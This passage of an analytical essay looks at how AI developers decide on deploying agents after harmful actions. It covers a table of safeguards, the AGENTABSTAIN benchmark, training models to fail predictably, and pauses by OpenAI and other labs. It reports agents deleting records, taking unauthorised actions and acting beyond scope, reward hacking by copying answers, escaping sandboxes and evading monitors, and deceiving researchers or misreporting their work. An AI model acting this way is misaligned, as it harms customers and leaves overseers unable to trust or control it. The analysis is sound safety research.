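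To rely on a disposition alone, a developer would need to know the causes of a model's behavior well enough to predict its failures. Researchers could fairly test whether they know enough by studying a model's internals, writing down the situations in which they expect it to do harm, and only then running it in those situations and many others. The developer would also need to know how often its audits miss something. The 3/n bound applies here too, so to show that an audit misses fewer than 1% of misaligned models, Anthropic would have to try it on about 300 model organisms without a single miss. These would also have to resemble the misaligned models that training might produce by accident, and nobody knows what those look like.

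Such evidence would be more useful than a rate in one respect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults, and they see advantages in the second kind for systems that stay in use for a long time. If a company could be 99% sure that its agent has no tendency to delete records in any situation, the chance of losing records to such a tendency would be at most 1%, however many runs the agent did. With a measured rate, even a very low one, the chance of a loss grows with every run. But an agent without any such tendency can still mistype a path, so the company would also need a measured rate for slips.

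## How the answer changes decisions about deployment

Suppose a developer's agent has completed ten million runs and permanently deleted a customer's records in one of them. A single deletion gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million. At ten million runs a day, the developer could expect anything from one deletion every 40 days to five or six a day.

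Before the developer knows the cause, it can remove the permission that made the deletion permanent, save the full record of the run, and rerun the incident many times. After that, the right response depends on what it finds.

If the deletion was a slip, the measured rate is a fair estimate of the future rate. If the developer makes deletions recoverable, or its customers can accept the remaining risk, it can keep the agent in use.

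If the agent was reckless, its average rate of deleting records across all runs is misleading. Suppose it deleted the records to get past an obstacle that comes up in one run in 10,000. It then deletes records in about one in 1,000 of the runs with that obstacle. The developer should find the other jobs with such obstacles, keep the agent away from them for now, and check whether training rewarded this kind of shortcut.

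If the agent had a misaligned goal, its clean runs are poor evidence about what it would do with a better opportunity to pursue that goal. The developer should stop using the agent wherever it could do irreparable damage, including on the developer's own systems, until the developer knows how widely the goal affects the agent's behavior.

### Six measures and three causes

| Measure | Slip | Reckless tendency | Misaligned goal |
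|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Work | Work if the agent can't get round them | Work if they hold against repeated, possibly hidden attempts |
| Backups and delays | Work for data, but not for leaks | Work if the agent can't reach the backup | Work if the agent can't reach the backup and someone notices in time |
| Human confirmation of irreversible acts | Works if the person checks properly | Works if a separate program enforces it | Weaker, because the agent may disguise the act |
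| Second check by the same model | Works for random slips, but not for shared misreadings | Weak, because the checker may accept the same shortcut | Unreliable, because the checker may share the goal |
| Retraining | Does little about a random slip | Can work, especially if training had rewarded the behavior | May remove the goal or only teach the model to hide it |
| Withdrawal | Works, but is usually out of proportion | Works, but narrower limits may be enough | Works for customers, but not for the developer's internal use |

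Permissions, backups and withdrawal can work under all three causes because they limit what an action can do. The main question is whether they work in practice. For example, a system might keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. That is plenty of time to notice a missing customer database, but an agent that wanted to do damage could delete files that nobody opens for months.

Human confirmation of every irreversible act is hard to scale. If 1% of ten million daily runs include such an act, people have to answer 100,000 requests a day, which takes about 100 people working eight-hour days at 30 seconds per request. If one run in ten million is harmful, one of those requests will be harmful, and a reviewer could easily approve it out of habit. The developer can reduce the number of requests by asking only about large or unusual deletions. It should also show reviewers the actual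 command and the files it affects, since the agent's description may be wrong or misleading.

Among safeguards, the value of a second check by the same model depends most on the cause of the harmful actions. If deletions are random slips and the checker misses one in 100, the rate falls from one in ten million to one in a billion. But if they are reckless shortcuts and the checker approves nine in ten, for the same reasons that the agent took them, the rate falls by only 10%. As in the beta-factor model, shared failures limit how much adding checkers of the same kind can help.

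Some evidence suggests that retraining reduces recklessness. Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Mythos Preview several times in response to the model's reckless actions, and all the severe incidents it reported came before some of the most effective changes. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings. At OpenAI, training may have made the problem worse. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success. A developer that finds such a reward can remove it, but that would not prevent mistakes such as a mistyped path.

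A developer can still run a model after withdrawing it from sale. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was never for sale.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose an agent does ten million runs a day, each worth $2 to customers, and one run in ten million causes a deletion that costs them $1 million on average. If the developer mistakes a slip for a misaligned goal and withdraws the agent, customers lose $20 million in value a day to avoid an expected $1 million in damage. They may also switch to an older agent that deletes things more often.

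Mistaking a slip for recklessness does less harm than mistaking recklessness for a slip. The developer pays for retraining that doesn't fix the problem, has to restart its count of runs without a harmful action, and may end up with an agent that refuses more legitimate jobs.

The opposite mistake does little harm at first. If the developer treats recklessness as a slip, it might add a backup and a check on file paths, then consider the problem solved. But the next time something blocks the agent, the agent might instead publish a password, which a backup can't undo.

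Mistaking a misaligned goal for a slip or recklessness could be the most dangerous error. The developer would train away only the behavior it had seen, get a good test result, and restore the agent's permissions.

A developer usually has to act before it is sure. Let q be the probability that a misaligned goal caused the deletion, L the expected extra damage from keeping the agent in use during the investigation if it does have such a goal, and C the cost of withdrawing it for that time. Withdrawal is worthwhile if

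q × L > C

In this example, two weeks without the agent cost about $266 million, after subtracting the damage avoided. If L is $50 billion, the developer should withdraw the agent even if q is only about 0.5%. If tight permissions limit L to $500 million, q would have to be above 53% to justify withdrawal. Nobody can estimate q accurately enough to tell 0.5% from 0.1%, so the developer may do better to work on reducing L.

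### Whether agents stop before irreversible acts

Deploying agents safely would take much less effort if they recognised when to stop and ask. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

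A program checked whether the agent had taken the critical action, and another AI model judged the agent's final reply. Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop.

The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three models tried to transfer $5 million without proper grounds and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

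In tasks where the reason to stop came up only during the work, Liu and colleagues found that 74% of the failures happened after a tool had shown the agent that reason. This fits recklessness better than an unlucky guess, but the agent may also have failed to take the warning into account. They ran each task only once per model, so their results can't show which failures would recur.

In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't, so anyone who read only its final message would have been misled. In 16 pairs, nearly every model did the job correctly when it should have, but at most one model stopped when it should have, so a checker from a different developer would probably have missed these cases too.

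More cautious models can be worse at acting when they should. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), while Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.6% at stopping and 91.7% at acting. A company that handles mostly routine jobs might reasonably prefer Gemini 3 Flash, as long as another safeguard prevents irreversible mistakes.

These percentages are good evidence that a company shouldn't let the agent decide when to ask for confirmation. A separate program should hold back every irreversible command until a person or a fixed rule allows it, much as the account balance stopped the transfers. The percentages aren't estimates of how often agents do harm in real work, because half of the tasks contained a reason to stop, and newer models may do better.

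### Training models to fail predictably

Retraining usually aims to make failures rarer. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, instead train models so that tests give a better forecast of their worst failures. They start from the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the riskiest inputs in a test. If S(τ) is the share of inputs whose risk score (how close the model comes to failing) is above τ, the method assumes that for high scores

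log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

It fits this line to the highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer inputs.

The forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots, scoring each message by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

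To correct this, they repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small part that represents the test and a large part that represents real use. They make the forecast from the small part, measure its error on the large part, and adjust the model to reduce that error. Because a model could also become more predictable by getting worse, they let an input influence the training only when this would lower its risk score.

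In one experiment, a language model had instructions never to reveal a password. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to be safer reduced it by a factor of less than six. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but the new method changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts much less. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on rare traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well.

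The gain on the toxic messages was smaller. With a gentler version of the training, a small Qwen model's squared error typically fell to about a third.

This training could let a developer trust a measured rate more without fully diagnosing the cause. But it needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure, and it can use only the rare situations in its training set. The forecast will also always have some error, because the highest scores in any small test vary by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that the training improved the forecast in language models with up to eight billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models. They didn't study a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a model could make the forecast look accurate until people relied on it.

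### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

When Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos Preview in April 2026, it left honest mistakes out of its threat model. But it gave customers advice that was broader in effect, urging them not to use the model in settings where its reckless actions "could lead to hard-to-reverse harms". It said that Claude Code's auto mode, which can block some risky actions, appeared to reduce the danger substantially but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

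The main reason for this advice was how severe the harmful actions were. It can't have been their rate, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely. When it did, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with earlier models. The warning mentions recklessness because that was the suspected cause, but following it would also protect customers against slips.

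Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners because it feared that attackers would use the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. That decision was also based on the severity of the possible harm, but the harm would have come from people misusing the model, not from its own rare failures.

Google DeepMind treats the cause of harm as central. *Risk Areas*, a summary of its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, says DeepMind groups risks by the kind of remedy they need. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment means the system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend.

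DeepMind relies on standard safety engineering, such as testing, verification and redundancy, to handle AI mistakes, and expects it to work about as well as it does for human mistakes. Its strategy focuses on misalignment and deliberate misuse. It proposes to address misalignment through better oversight and training of the model, with monitoring and access controls as a backup.

DeepMind's distinction is useful for planning research but harder to apply to a single incident, such as a deleted database. A reckless deletion counts as misalignment if the agent knew that its developer wouldn't want it, and as a mistake if it didn't. Determining what the agent knew may require internal evidence like that Anthropic collected on Mythos Preview. Redundancy also deserves less confidence when it relies on copies of one model, because they share many of their mistakes, while two human operators are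 less likely to misread the same instruction in the same way.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught. The kind of failure mattered more to this decision than its frequency, because OpenAI could no longer rely on those tests to predict how the model would behave.

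OpenAI went further after the attack on Hugging Face later that month came to light. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research systems until it had checked each type of work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

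The possible severity of future incidents and the suspected cause both mattered. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and trains models to be more honest about their actions. It doesn't mention a rate of harmful actions that would have triggered the pause or allowed it to end. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman describes the measures as a response to capabilities "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Anthropic said its own most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

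OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That could interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but it would be too slow to stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted the company's data in nine seconds.

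In September OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. One group of agents had found keys to a government data service, and another had reposted public information elsewhere. OpenAI later gave a more specific reason for the pause, which was that one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

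OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of its research systems. They found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

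These repairs limit how much damage an agent can do, whatever its reasons for trying to get out. They fit OpenAI's own rule of slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. They don't show whether OpenAI also changed what made the research model look for a way out. On October 22, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

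### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra depended more clearly on the model's disposition. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within scope, acting only with authorisation and reporting its actions openly.

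These are tendencies, and OpenAI acted on them before the model had harmed any customers. But a company can also express such a standard as a rate, such as the share of test runs in which a model acts outside its scope. The stated reasons don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it misbehaved too often or because any deception of this kind was unacceptable.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet. thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become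 more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

Open reporting was one of the standards GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet, so a decline in open reporting didn't by itself rule out a release. GPT-6.2 Astra's lapses may have been milder or rarer, or OpenAI may have trusted the new safeguards to contain them. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how often each model misreported its work in the same tests, and what it left out.
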